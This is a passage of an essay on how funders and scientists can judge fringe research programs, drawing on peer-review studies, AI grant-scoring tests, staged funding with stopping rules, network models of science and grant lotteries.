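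This distinction doesn't always hold either. It seemed that birds able to sense magnetism could be trained to respond to it, yet 11 of 13 results with pigeons were negative. Wiltschko and Wiltschko explain that a bird uses its compass to go somewhere, so it may ignore the field in a training box. It also has no reason to expect the field to change suddenly. Later experiments succeeded by setting the field before the bird went in and giving the bird a direction to find. A missing effect is strong evidence against a claim only if people understand why the effect should appear. Physicists knew how to detect neutrons in 1989, but biologists in 1968 had little idea how a bird would use a magnetic sense.

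A researcher's standing helped an outsider even less. Weber and the two Utah chemists had more impressive records than Alfred Wegener had in geology or Barry Marshall had in medicine. Gradowski reports that nearly all the successful fringe theories she studied came from people outside the subject or outside institutions altogether, but Velikovsky was an outsider too. Standing mainly affects whose claims get checked. Franklin points out that scientists consider a claimant's credibility when deciding whether to investigate, and that a claim nobody investigates has almost no chance of acceptance. If an unknown engineer had reported Weber's data, scientists might never have refuted the claim, and it would not appear in a comparison like this one.

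The growth test matched which programs turned out to be right more closely than any other test, but a program grows only if people work on it. Continental drift produced little in the 1940s, although the theory was no less true than before.

Of the six tests, response to failure is the best guide to legitimacy. Intermediate results matter mostly because they give a program chances to fail, and detailed criticism matters because it shows that other people can find mistakes. Fit, independent confirmation and growth are better guides to truth than to legitimacy, so failing those tests should not count against the honesty of a program like Weber's. Standing is a poor guide to legitimacy or truth, at least among claims prominent enough for historians to study.

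### Should scientists be more tolerant of fringe theories?

Gradowski goes further, concluding from cases like the bird compass that scientists should be more willing to let even very strange theories be explored. She argues that scientists have delayed important research by deriding theories they now accept. For centuries, astronomers dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky. Fifteen journals rejected Lynn Margulis's paper arguing that parts of complex cells descend from bacteria. Specialists attributed the Golgi body, a structure inside cells, to bad staining for more than half a century. Sailors reported 235 sightings of glowing seas between 1915 and 1993, but scientists did not confirm one from satellite images until 2005. The tolerance Gradowski recommends means, at a minimum, not interfering with the research, and she stresses that one can tolerate a theory without believing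 it.

The obvious objection is that she counts the successes and leaves out the failures. Ridicule has a likelihood ratio like any other sign, and her cases supply only half of it. Take the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are good, and invent two sets of figures for ridicule:

| | Good proposals ridiculed | Bad proposals ridiculed | Chance that a ridiculed proposal is good |
|---|---|---|---|
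| Scientists ridicule 30% of good and 90% of bad proposals | 15 | 855 | 1.7% |
| Scientists ridicule 30% of both | 15 | 285 | 5% |

Ridicule is evidence against a proposal in the first row and uninformative in the second, yet a historian would find the same 15 ridiculed successes in both. Nobody has counted the bad theories that scientists ridiculed, but the size of viXra, a preprint server that accepts almost anything, gives some idea of the scale. It held more than 10,000 papers when Collins and colleagues wrote about it. If one in a thousand contained an important truth, that would still be at least ten papers, enough for a chapter on vindicated outsiders.

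Gradowski anticipates the objection. She grants that the vast majority of fringe theories seem to fail, but replies that little follows from this, because intolerance makes them more likely to fail. She adds that most mainstream theories also fail in the end. Her first point is a good one, because a theory that nobody tested should not count as a failure, and continental drift would have looked like a failure in the 1940s. The reply works less well for cold fusion, which dozens of laboratories tested at once.

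It doesn't fully explain the bird compass either. Two prominent scientists, Erwin Stresemann and Donald Griffin, thought the magnetic field might guide birds but rejected the idea after failing to find evidence for it. Some of the century's delay therefore came from the difficulty of designing a good experiment, which more tolerance would not have removed.

Gradowski also argues that tolerance need not cost much, because fringe researchers usually pay for their own work. This may be true of leaving them alone, but it doesn't much help a funder, who has to decide which projects to pay for. She thinks a general calculation of risks and benefits is not yet realistic, and she doubts that past successes can supply criteria, since the researchers behind them often broke the same rules as everyone else on the fringe. The six cases mostly support her on that last point. They also suggest that funders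 could practice tolerance more cheaply by paying for a decisive check when one is available. Physicists treated Weber's claim this way, and within a few years they knew he was wrong.

### What six cases can't show

The six cases are a biased sample of research programs, because historians write about episodes like continental drift, cold fusion and Velikovsky that make good stories. The sample contains no ordinary failures, such as a sensible project that found nothing and ended quietly. Only one of the six was clearly crackpot from early on, so we can't estimate even a rough likelihood ratio for legitimacy from them.

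Hindsight also affects the scoring, since Wegener's bad measurements of Greenland are easier to forgive now that we know the continents move. The choice of dates matters too, because both drift and the bacterial theory of ulcers would have scored badly on several tests in the mid-1950s, and a sceptic could choose that period to show that the tests reject correct theories. Some of the philosophers who proposed the criteria behind the tests had already studied drift or ulcers, so those cases are not independent checks of the criteria.

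A test could also sort the cases correctly by chance. If a test has nothing to do with truth and three of the six programs happen to pass it, there is a 1 in 20 chance that those are exactly the three that were right. With six independent tests of this kind, the chance that at least one sorts the cases perfectly is about 26%. The distinction between a missing mechanism and a missing effect deserves similar suspicion, because it was drawn from these same cases after their outcomes were known.

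A better sample would include programs regardless of how they turned out, such as every proposal that one funder received over five years, including the rejected ones. Two people who did not know the outcomes would score each proposal on the six tests, using only documents from the time. Obscure programs would be best, since a rater who recognised cold fusion would already know how it ended. Twenty years later, other specialists would judge separately whether the central claim was right and whether the researchers had let people find their errors. They would need a third category for claims that nobody had properly tested, which would answer Gradowski's complaint.

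The sample would have to be large. If a sign appeared in 80% of good programs and 60% of bad ones, researchers would need about 80 of each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If 5% of proposals were good, they would have to collect about 1,600 to find 80 good ones. Software could help with some of the work. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) sorted more than 189,000 articles into fields automatically and found the same general change in collaboration networks across many of them. But published articles leave out ideas that no journal would print, so the proposals would have to come from funders' files. The analysts would also need to allow for which proposals were funded, because a rejected proposal is less likely ever to be shown to be right.

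## How well expert reviewers pick out good and novel work

Most of the six tests require someone who knows the subject, so funders send proposals to expert reviewers. Researchers have studied these reviewers through experiments, in which they control who reads which proposal, and through records that link reviewers' scores to later results. Experiments are better for explaining why a score is high or low, but only the records can show whether the work that scored high later did well.

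### Closer experts give lower scores

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran the experiment reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* inside an American medical school's grant competition for research on hormone-related diseases. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers as reviewers and randomly assigned each 15 of the 150 proposals, for a total of 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written it or who else was reviewing it.

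A librarian labelled every proposal with standard medical keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues compared these with the keywords on each reviewer's own papers. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals that more closely matched their own work. The closest pairings scored about one point lower than the most distant ones, and the standard deviation of all the scores was 2.6. Proposals were assigned to reviewers at random, so specialists can't simply have drawn the worse ones.

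Scores fell steadily as proposals got closer to the reviewer's field. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more faults, while a proposal's strengths are easier for everyone to see. Rivalry doesn't fit the results well, since scores didn't drop suddenly for the nearest rivals and senior reviewers behaved much like junior ones. If specialists do notice more faults, their low scores contain real information, but a funder can't compare them directly with generalists' scores. Ranking the proposals by the closest reviewers' scores alone moved them an average of 32 places out of 150, though part of that shift probably comes from relying on fewer scores.

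### The novelty penalty

The same experiment is the best-known evidence that reviewers dislike novel ideas. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. After statistical adjustments, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. In a working paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), the same team had estimated that each additional standard deviation of novelty lowered a proposal's rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150. The competition gave prizes to the top 12, so a drop of seven places would have moved the eighth-best proposal to fifteenth, too low to win one.

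This result is less secure than the one about specialists, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal. The estimate of 2.67 points comes from only 689 pairs, all involving applicants from the host university, and it depends heavily on adjustments for factors such as the topic and the author's publications. Without any adjustments, the penalty is 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, too small to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues answer that adding further adjustments generally made the penalty larger. The 2016 paper also found that scores rose with novelty at first and fell mainly for the most novel fifth of proposals, whereas the working paper had described a uniform penalty.

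A penalty for novelty is a mistake only if novel proposals deserve better scores than they get. Boudreau and colleagues had no independent measure of the proposals' quality, and they say they can't rule out that highly novel proposals have worse prospects on average.

Studies of other funders mostly suggest that reviewers penalise novel work. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites studies in which the European Research Council selected fewer high-risk projects and a Swiss funder gave lower ratings to researchers with a record of novel work. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites a 2025 study by Azoulay and Greenblatt in which American medical reviewers seemed to penalise scientists who changed direction when renewing a grant. Wang also cites a 2018 review of 105 studies, which concluded that a bias against innovative work was the clearest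 documented effect of grant review. The penalty is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Reviewers who see each other's scores

Many funders let reviewers share their assessments before settling on a score. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) tested the effects of this through experiments in two medical grant competitions, with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. Each reviewer scored a proposal alone, saw a range of scores that the researchers had invented but attributed to other reviewers, and could then revise the original score.

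Reviewers who saw scores lower than their own cut their score by 0.76 points on average, on scales of eight or nine points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. But reviewers who started near the top of the scale could hardly see higher scores, and those near the bottom could hardly see lower ones. A fairer comparison uses only reviewers who started in the middle and could have seen either. In that group, the simplest analysis gives a cut of 0.63 and a rise of 0.56, a difference well within the margin of error. When Lane and colleagues compare each reviewer's responses to different proposals, the difference widens, with a cut of 0.91 and a rise of 0.51. Reviewers probably do respond more strongly to lower scores than to higher ones, but the difference may be much smaller than in the first comparison.

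The reviewers' explanations are more worrying. One reviewer gave a proposal a 5, saw scores of 1 to 3, and lowered the 5 to a 3, explaining that the applicants had not dealt with an important confounding factor and that the clinical impact would be minimal. The fault may well have been real, but the reviewer raised it in response to low scores that came with no criticism. Reviewers devoted 85% of their comments to the proposal's merits and weaknesses after seeing lower scores, compared with 74% after higher scores and 62% after scores like their own.

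Lane and colleagues conclude that sharing scores among reviewers favours safe proposals with few weaknesses over those with the best balance of strengths and weaknesses. They did not test whether sharing lowered the scores of novel proposals more than others, or whether the revised scores were less accurate. But a funder can easily avoid the problem by collecting every reviewer's score and reasons before sharing any of them.

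### What journals rejected

Clancy's *What does peer review know?* reviews several studies that compare reviewers' opinions with later citations. In one, Siler, Lee and Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals published 62 of them, and 757 others eventually appeared elsewhere. Manuscripts with better reviews generally received more citations, although the relationship was weak. The journals had rejected the 14 most cited manuscripts, 12 of them without peer review.

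The journals accepted so few manuscripts that they could easily have missed all of the top 14 by chance. If they had picked 62 of the 1,008 at random, they would have done so about 40% of the time. Of the 1,008, 772 were rejected without review by at least one of the journals, so by chance alone about 11 of the top 14 would have been among them. The record shows that these journals were not good at finding important work, but not that they were hostile to it. It is also better evidence about editors than about reviewers, who never saw most of the 14. Editors may also have had sensible reasons for rejecting a paper, such as that it suited a specialist journal better.

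Editors also make most of the decisions at other leading journals. The University of Vermont's *New study reveals editorial trends top science journals* describes an analysis of more than 110,000 submissions to *Science* and *Science Advances*. Editors at *Science* rejected about 80% of submissions before review. Together, the two journals accepted 11.6% of papers from the most prestigious institutions and 3.4% from the least prestigious. The researchers could not assess the papers, so they don't know how much of that gap reflects quality.

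Economics provides a larger test of the reviewers themselves. Card and DellaVigna (2017), in *What do Editors Maximize?*, studied about 30,000 submissions to four journals. They counted citations to rejected papers too, which is possible because economists often post drafts online. To stop a few famous papers from dominating the averages, they used a compressed scale. Converted back, their figures for papers with two reviewers are roughly:

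| The two reviewers' recommendations | Typical number of citations |
|---|---|
| Both "reject" | 6 |
| One "reject", one strong "revise and resubmit" | 12 |
| Both strong "revise and resubmit" | 30 |

Reviewers' opinions were quite informative, even though any two reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly (a correlation of about 0.25). Editors' judgments were also informative, since papers they sent to reviewers and then rejected still received about 80% more citations than papers they rejected immediately.

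Card and DellaVigna also found that economists were harder on established authors. Among papers with similar reviews, those by authors with eight recent publications received two to three times as many citations as those by authors with none. Specialists who compared matched pairs of papers for the researchers did not think the prolific authors were cited more than they deserved. A funder who uses the standing test therefore can't assume that reviewers have already credited applicants for a good record.

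A rejected manuscript usually gets another chance at a different journal. Clancy reports that in the medical sample, no highly cited paper took more than 500 days to appear elsewhere. A research program that needs money before it can start may have no other funder to turn to, so a funder's mistaken rejection can do more harm than a journal's.

### Review scores and the results of grants

The largest study of grant review covers 137,215 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared each grant's review score with the papers, citations and patents that followed. They adjusted for the field, the year and the applicant's publications, degrees, earlier grants and institution. The table shows how these outcomes differed when a grant's score was one standard deviation (about 10 percentile points) worse.

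| Result of the grant | Difference |
|---|---|
| Publications | 7% fewer |
| Citations | 15% fewer |
| Papers among the most cited 1% | 19% fewer |
| Papers among the most cited 0.1% | 22% fewer |
| Patents that built on the research | 14% fewer |

The difference in citations was about 20% before Li and Agha took the applicants' records into account, and most of it remained afterwards. This suggests that reviewers saw something in the proposals that a funder could not have learned from a CV. The scores were also most informative about the most cited papers, which would be surprising if reviewers were rejecting every bold idea. Pierre Azoulay, an economist who was not involved in the study, told Williams that the NIH was doing "a pretty good job" (*Study: Peer Review Predicts Success*).

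In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) analysed the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, because the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. In a random pair of one grant with above-average citations and one with below-average citations, the more cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations, and 17% of the grants with the best possible score produced no citations.

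The two results are more compatible than their titles suggest. The average grant in Li and Agha's sample led to 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations. But the standard deviation was 574, because a few grants led to thousands of citations and many to very few. Dividing 44 by 574 gives a correlation of roughly 0.08, and squaring that gives the share of variation in citations that the scores explain, about 0.6%, which is close to what Fang and colleagues found. Review scores can therefore improve the average result of thousands of grants and still be nearly useless for choosing between two good proposals. Clancy prefers Li and Agha's method because it handles such uneven data better, but thinks neither analysis shows the scores to be very informative.

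Both analyses have a more basic problem because they include only grants that the NIH funded, which leaves out the proposals reviewers liked least. In 2009 the US government's economic stimulus gave the NIH money for projects it would normally have turned down. Clancy reports that 4% of these led to a paper in the most cited 5%, compared with 7% of normally funded projects. The stimulus-funded projects did worse on average, but not by so much that the NIH could safely ignore such proposals.

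Luck matters most near the cut-off. Wang cites an Australian study of 2,705 applications, in which 59% of the 620 successful ones would sometimes have failed with a different set of reviewers. (Some funders respond by drawing lots among such proposals, as the next section describes.)

### Should one enthusiast be enough?

An unusual program may convince only one reviewer on a panel, so some funders give each reviewer a "golden ticket" that guarantees money for one proposal the others would reject. Wang tested this reasoning on 10,625 submissions rejected by a large AI conference that makes its reviews public. Rejected papers usually appear elsewhere, so Wang could count their citations.

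Wang asked which rejected papers the conference should have accepted if it had had 10% more places. Those with the highest average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, which did about as well as rejected papers picked at random. On this evidence, a funder should fund a few more proposals by average score before giving reviewers golden tickets, which let one reviewer get a proposal funded.

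However, the test may underestimate the tickets, because no reviewer in it actually had one. Reviewers can give high scores freely, but a reviewer with a single ticket might save it for a proposal they understood unusually well. Wang also had citation data for only about 70% of the eligible papers.

Some evidence suggests that individual judgement can help. Li and Agha found that the few NIH grants that officials funded despite very poor scores did better than expected from those scores. At ARPA-E, the agency that made the recent cold fusion awards, program directors choose projects themselves and tend to favour proposals that divide reviewers. A study that Wang cites found no significant loss in the projects' short-term performance. In both cases, the person making the exception had seen the reviews and was responsible for the result.

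### Can AI models do better?

In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six AI models score 2,267 recent British grant applications and compared the scores with the original reviews. The best model was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which read each application ten times with differently worded instructions. The table shows average rank correlations, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

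| | With one outside reviewer | With one member of the final panel |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Another person in the same role | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The model matched one reviewer nearly as well as a second reviewer did, mainly because the reviewers agreed so little with each other. It did much worse against panel members, but they had read the outside reviews before scoring, and some of their agreement may come from that rather than from better judgement. The model also saw only two sections of each application.

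These figures are weak evidence about the strongest AI models of 2026, because the researchers used small and mid-sized models. The funder required them to work offline to protect confidential proposals. In an earlier test on old Swedish medical proposals, *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) found a correlation of at most 0.33 between a model's scores and the experts' average scores. Gemma reached that figure when given only the titles and summaries, and it agreed less with the experts when it read the full text.

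Agreement with reviewers is also the wrong goal for a model if reviewers predict results poorly, because a model that matched them perfectly would repeat their mistakes. A better test would be to have models and experts predict the outcomes of the same projects. Thelwall and colleagues mention a study of proposals at the American physics laboratory Fermilab, in which older machine-learning methods predicted several measures of project success well. That study did not compare the methods' predictions with expert scores, so it can't show whether a funder would gain by switching from experts to models.

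AI reviewers may also help or hurt novel work, depending on the system. *PRISM* (2026) compared human and AI reviewers' claims about the novelty of papers. Human reviewers called the work novel in 62% of these claims, the AI system SEA in 83%, and another system, DeepReview, in only 41%. If a funder switched from one of these systems to the other, the same proposals could look much more or less original.

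### What a specialist's opinion is worth

Most of these records use citations to measure success, but mistaken papers can be highly cited. Joseph Weber's much-cited but mistaken 1970 paper on gravitational waves would count as a success in a study like Li and Agha's. Citations also accumulate slowly for work ahead of its field, the kind a novelty penalty would hurt most.

Nearly all the submissions were ordinary science by trained researchers. People like Immanuel Velikovsky rarely apply to the NIH, so the studies measure how well reviewers rank sound proposals, not how well they separate legitimate programs from crackpot ones. The second task may be easier. Fang and colleagues say researchers generally agree that reviewers can tell a sound application from a seriously flawed one, although their own data don't test this claim.

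A good score is weak evidence when choosing among sound proposals. Fang and colleagues calculate that if the NIH could fund only half of the grants in their sample, a grant in the more cited half would have a 58% chance of being funded, compared with about 42% for a grant in the less cited half. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, far below the 4 in the worked example near the beginning. A funder who treats a single review as strong evidence, whether it is favourable or unfavourable, will be much too confident.

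More reviewers help, up to a point. If two reviewers' scores have a correlation of *r*, and their errors are independent, the average of *k* reviewers should correlate with the average of another *k* by

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With the British figure of 0.24, the average scores of two groups of four reviewers should correlate at about 0.56, and those of two groups of eight at about 0.72. But averaging removes only the errors that differ between reviewers, so if all eight mark down novel work, its average score will be too low as well.

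The specialist-engagement test should therefore rest on what specialists have examined, not on whether they approve. A low score is partly to be expected from a close specialist, so it helps to see how the same person scored other proposals. Reviewers' reasons are more useful than their scores, because the applicants can answer an objection and a second specialist can check it. In 1989, the objection to cold fusion that a watt of fusion should produce neutrons was more useful to a funder than any score. Reasons are also more useful than scores in the reviews of agent foundations papers, discussed later.

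## How to fund a program whose promise cannot be read

A favourable review usually changes a funder's odds too little to change the decision. Suppose a program has a 2% chance of being right, would be worth 1,000 if it were, and costs 50. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) It returns 20 on average, so a funder who pays for the whole program loses 30 on average. The funder would break even at a 5% chance. A favourable review with a likelihood ratio of 1.4, the figure from the previous section, raises the chance from 2% to only 2.8%. Three such reviews would raise it to just above 5% if the reviewers' errors were independent.

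### Paying for a pilot first

The funder could pay for a small test before deciding. Suppose a pilot study costs 2, right programs pass it 90% of the time and wrong ones 10%, and the funder pays for the full program only after a pass. Out of 1,000 programs like this one, 20 are right, and 18 of those pass, along with 98 of the 980 wrong ones. The funder spends 2,000 on pilots and 5,800 on 116 full programs, and gets back 18,000, a gain of about 10 for each of the 1,000 programs.

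If wrong programs passed the pilot as often as right ones, a pass would carry no information. The funder should then refuse the full program whatever the result, so the pilot would waste 2. A funder who instead paid for every program that passed would lose much more. If 90% of all programs passed, the loss would be 29 per program, almost as much as with no pilot.

| Plan | Cost of pilot | Right programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Average gain or loss |
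|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund outright | No pilot | | | −30 |
| Selective pilot | 2 | 90% | 10% | +10.2 |
| Selective but expensive pilot | 5 | 90% | 10% | +7.2 |
| Cheap but lax pilot | 1 | 90% | 30% | +1.4 |
| Uninformative pilot, then refuse | 2 | 90% | 90% | −2 |

The pilot that costs 5 is a better buy than the one that costs 1, because only a third as many wrong programs pass it. A funder should therefore care more about how well a test separates good programs from wrong ones than about how little it costs.

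The funder also doesn't need an accurate estimate of the program's chance of being right, put here at 2%. The first pilot is better than either refusing or funding outright whenever that chance is between about 0.8% and 31%, so two advisers who put it at 2% and 20% should both recommend the pilot. They do need to agree on how often wrong programs would pass, but they can investigate that, for example by running the test on a setup where the effect can't occur, such as a cold fusion cell filled with ordinary water.

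### Stages and stopping rules

A staged grant repeats this step. After passing the first pilot, the example program has about a 16% chance of being right. Adding a second pilot that costs 5, is equally selective and has errors independent of the first pilot's would raise the plan's value from about 10 to 12. Later stages can cost more because fewer programs reach them, and those that do are more likely to be right.

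*The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (Fischer 2025) gives a large-scale example. Since the 1990s scientists have planned to build LISA, a gravitational-wave detector in space. A smaller mission, LISA Pathfinder, showed that the technology worked, and in 2015 detectors on the ground showed that there were gravitational waves to detect. The two results removed different doubts, and Fischer says together they considerably strengthened the case for LISA.

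Funding in stages saves money only if the funder stops the programs that fail, and researchers can nearly always explain a failure. If the funder in the example gives every program that fails the first pilot one more try, 19% of wrong programs get through instead of 10%, and the value of the plan falls from about 10 to 6. If the funder always allows another try, every wrong program eventually passes and the plan loses about 50 per program, more than funding everything outright. This example quantifies Feyerabend's complaint about the lack of a time limit. The funder and the researchers can prevent these losses by agreeing, before the first payment, which result will end the grant and who will judge it.

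A second try is reasonable if the pilot could not have detected the effect, as with the longitude measurements meant to test continental drift. A stopping rule can allow for this by requiring researchers to show first, as Joseph Weber's critics did, that their equipment would register an effect of the expected size. After that, they can't easily blame a negative result on poor equipment.

A rule written in advance may also become outdated. Penn and Bauer think funders should adjust their support as a project develops, in "dynamic trajectories of support", rather than decide its worth once. They would track a project's viability by how it responds to stable scientific practices, and its promise by how it responds to where practices and neighbouring projects seem to be heading. They would also check whether it adapts to changes in how people use its results, as climate modelling must when it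 informs policy. The assessors would be philosophers of science embedded in scientific projects who still submit their own work to other philosophers.

An assessor who spends years among a project's staff would notice changes that an annual report leaves out, but might find it hard to recommend closing the project. Support that can change at any time also makes it easier to put off stopping. One compromise is to let the assessor revise the plan between stages but not the stopping rule for the current stage.

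### Experiments that are useful either way

In the pilot example, a negative result was worth nothing. If learning that a program is wrong were worth 3, the selective pilot would gain another 2.6 per program on average, which is more than the pilot costs.

Some physicists have gone further and argued that a particular experiment will teach them something important whatever happens. They call such an argument a no-lose theorem. In *No-Lose Theorems and the Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, Fischer (2024) analyses these arguments with the kind of sum Curtis-Trudel and colleagues used, multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. If a positive and a negative result would both be valuable, and one of them is almost certain, the expected gain is large however likely each is. Suppose finding a new particle is worth 10 and ruling it out is worth 8. A believer who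 gives the particle a 90% chance expects a gain of 9.8, and a sceptic who gives it 10% expects 8.2, so both have reason to run the experiment. If ruling it out were worth nothing, the believer would expect 9 and the sceptic only 1.

The search for the Higgs boson is the standard example of success. In 1977 Benjamin Lee and two colleagues studied how particles called W bosons scatter off one another. Without a Higgs boson, the calculated probability of some scattering events rises with energy until it exceeds 1, which is impossible. A Higgs boson cancels the rise if its mass is below about 1 TeV, roughly a thousand times the mass of a proton. Physicists concluded that a collider able to reach these energies would find either the Higgs boson or something else new. Some doubted that the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they too had a reason to support it.

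A similar argument for supersymmetry, a theory that predicts partners for the known particles, has worked less well. Its supporters argued that some partners should appear at energies the collider could reach, because otherwise the mass of the Higgs boson would depend on an implausibly exact cancellation. The collider has found no conclusive evidence of them. Physicists then revised how exact a cancellation they would tolerate, so the negative result ruled out some versions of the theory but didn't settle whether the general idea was wrong.

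Fischer concludes that a no-lose argument works only if researchers can carry out the experiment with reasonable effort, its assumptions are plausible and every possible result matters. The argument for the Higgs relied on the rule that probabilities can't exceed 1, whereas the one for supersymmetry relied on a principle that many physicists now doubt. Fischer requires every result to matter because people can find a benefit in almost any failure. For example, one team that seemed to have seen neutrinos travelling faster than light learned that its equipment was badly connected, but nobody had funded the experiment to learn that. Fischer has since argued that clear signals, precision and simplicity also make an experiment more worth doing, because they raise the expected gain or lower the cost.

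A funder can use this reasoning without the physics by asking applicants to list, before the experiment, which versions of their claim would survive a negative result. If nearly all of them would, the experiment is not no-lose, because a negative result would rule out very little. This reasoning settles disagreements about how likely each result is, but not about how much the results are worth.

### Keeping a second option alive

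A funder who supports several teams may also need to consider how they influence one another. Zollman's 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* begins with four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment they understand well and a new one that might be better or worse. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The last two therefore try it, while the first two stay with the old treatment and learn nothing about the new one.

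The new treatment is better, but both trials happen to go slightly against it. When the four researchers share their results, their estimates fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. None of them now thinks the new treatment is probably better, so they stop trying it and never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been about 56% and she would have continued.

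Zollman then simulated larger groups. In each round, every researcher uses the option they think better, sees the results of the colleagues they are connected to, and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. A run ends when everyone has returned to the old option or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better. He compared a cycle, in which each researcher hears from two neighbours, with a wheel, in which one person is also connected to everybody, and a complete network, in which everyone hears from everyone. In 10,000 runs for each group size, the cycle found the better option most often and the complete network least often, though the complete network was much faster. In a sparse network such as the cycle, unlucky results discourage only a few people, and the others keep collecting evidence that may correct the mistake.

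Zollman's 2007 simulations used two almost equally good options, with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor repeated them with other values in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). For ten researchers making 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better option worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained little from limiting communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the cycle reached the right answer in every run and the complete network in 99.12% of them, but the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network.

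The benefit therefore appears mainly when there are few researchers, little data and only a small difference to detect. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that nobody knows which real communities the model fits, though many young fields seem to meet these conditions. They also cite work in which better-connected networks do better when some members are biased and only try to persuade the others, which matters if a field contains crackpots.

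The main historical illustration, the bacterial theory of ulcers, has problems too. Radomski and colleagues showed that researchers had mostly dropped the theory before Palmer's misleading study appeared. Doctors were also weighing several contributing causes, whereas the researchers in Zollman's model choose between two options. Radomski and colleagues think other historical examples may be hard to find.

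What researchers share may matter as much as how widely they share it. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated researchers who each considered both the phlogiston and the oxygen theory of burning. Half mostly observed how much gas a burning substance takes up. The other half observed changes in its mass, which distinguish the theories much better. When the researchers shared only what each theory led them to expect, the gas group went on favouring phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. The group with the better evidence was right in this simulation, but if a confident group were wrong, sharing its confidence could spread the error, as in Zollman's example.

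None of this justifies telling teams to keep their data from each other. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies, such as having some researchers keep exploring an option that looks unpromising, and requiring more data before anyone drops it. A funder can do both by giving a second team a fixed-term grant and including a minimum amount of data in the stopping rule. If a few stubborn researchers can help their field for a while, persisting after one bad result doesn't by itself make a program crackpot.

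### Drawing lots

When reviewers can't reliably rank the proposals near the cut-off, some funders choose among them at random. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has done this since 2022 for its Small Research Grants, which are worth £10,000 each. Fellows of the academy first decide which applications are good enough, and a lottery then picks the winners from those. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports the results of the first three years:

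| | Before the lottery | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per round | About 600 | More than 1,100 in the latest round |
| Applicants of Asian or Asian British heritage | 13% | 19% |
| Awards to this group | 11% | 17% |
| Applicants of Black or Black British heritage | 3% | 4% |
| Awards to this group | 2% | 3% |
| Awards to independent researchers or those outside Oxford, Cambridge and London | 85% | 87% |

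These changes don't show that the lottery removed a bias in reviewing. The share of awards going to Asian and Asian British researchers rose by six percentage points, but so did their share of applications, so most of the change probably came from who applied. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) also reports that, according to the academy's chief executive, rejected applicants accepted the outcome more readily.

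The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years were too few to find out how the research turned out. A lottery can produce good evidence on this, since winners and losers differ only by chance. New Zealand's Health Research Council began drawing lots among shortlisted applicants in 2013, and Barnett, Blakely and colleagues compared the winners with the losers in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*. They followed 88 people for an average of 3.8 years, a sample in which only a large effect would be easy to see. Their comparison tests whether money helps researchers, not whether a lottery picks better projects than reviewers do.

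A funder loses little by using a lottery if reviewers can barely rank the proposals. If half the proposals that pass the first stage are good, choosing among them by reviews with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 would raise the share of good grants from 50% to about 58%. A lottery gives up that gain, but it takes less work and reduces the influence of biases such as the one against novelty. Reviewers still run the first stage, though, so a novel proposal they reject never enters the draw. About 60% of the academy's applicants have passed this stage in each round of the trial. If applicants used chatbots to write thousands of plausible but bad proposals and reviewers passed them, the lottery would fund them in proportion to their numbers.

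### Programs with no cheap test

A pilot as selective as the first one in the example is worth buying for up to about 12. If the cheapest test of that quality costs more, the funder again loses money on average. Spreading the money over many such programs doesn't help. Funding fifty would give about a 64% chance that at least one was right, but would cost 2,500 and return only 1,000 on average. Choosing among them by lottery would lose the same amount on average per program funded.

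Before giving up, the funder can pay someone to look for an indirect test, like Alexander du Toit's comparison of rocks on both sides of the Atlantic. The danger is settling for milestones that are easy to check but have little to do with the claim, such as a target number of papers or workshops. Wrong programs can reach those about as often as right ones, so they correspond to the uninformative pilot in the table.

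Requiring a test from everyone would also exclude some good research. Exploratory work often has no single hypothesis to check, and Fischer warns that making no-lose arguments compulsory would favour projects that already have a strong theory. Funding agencies may already have a similar bias. Fischer cites the philosopher Chris Haufe, who argued that they prefer research that tests hypotheses because its risks and significance are easier to assess.

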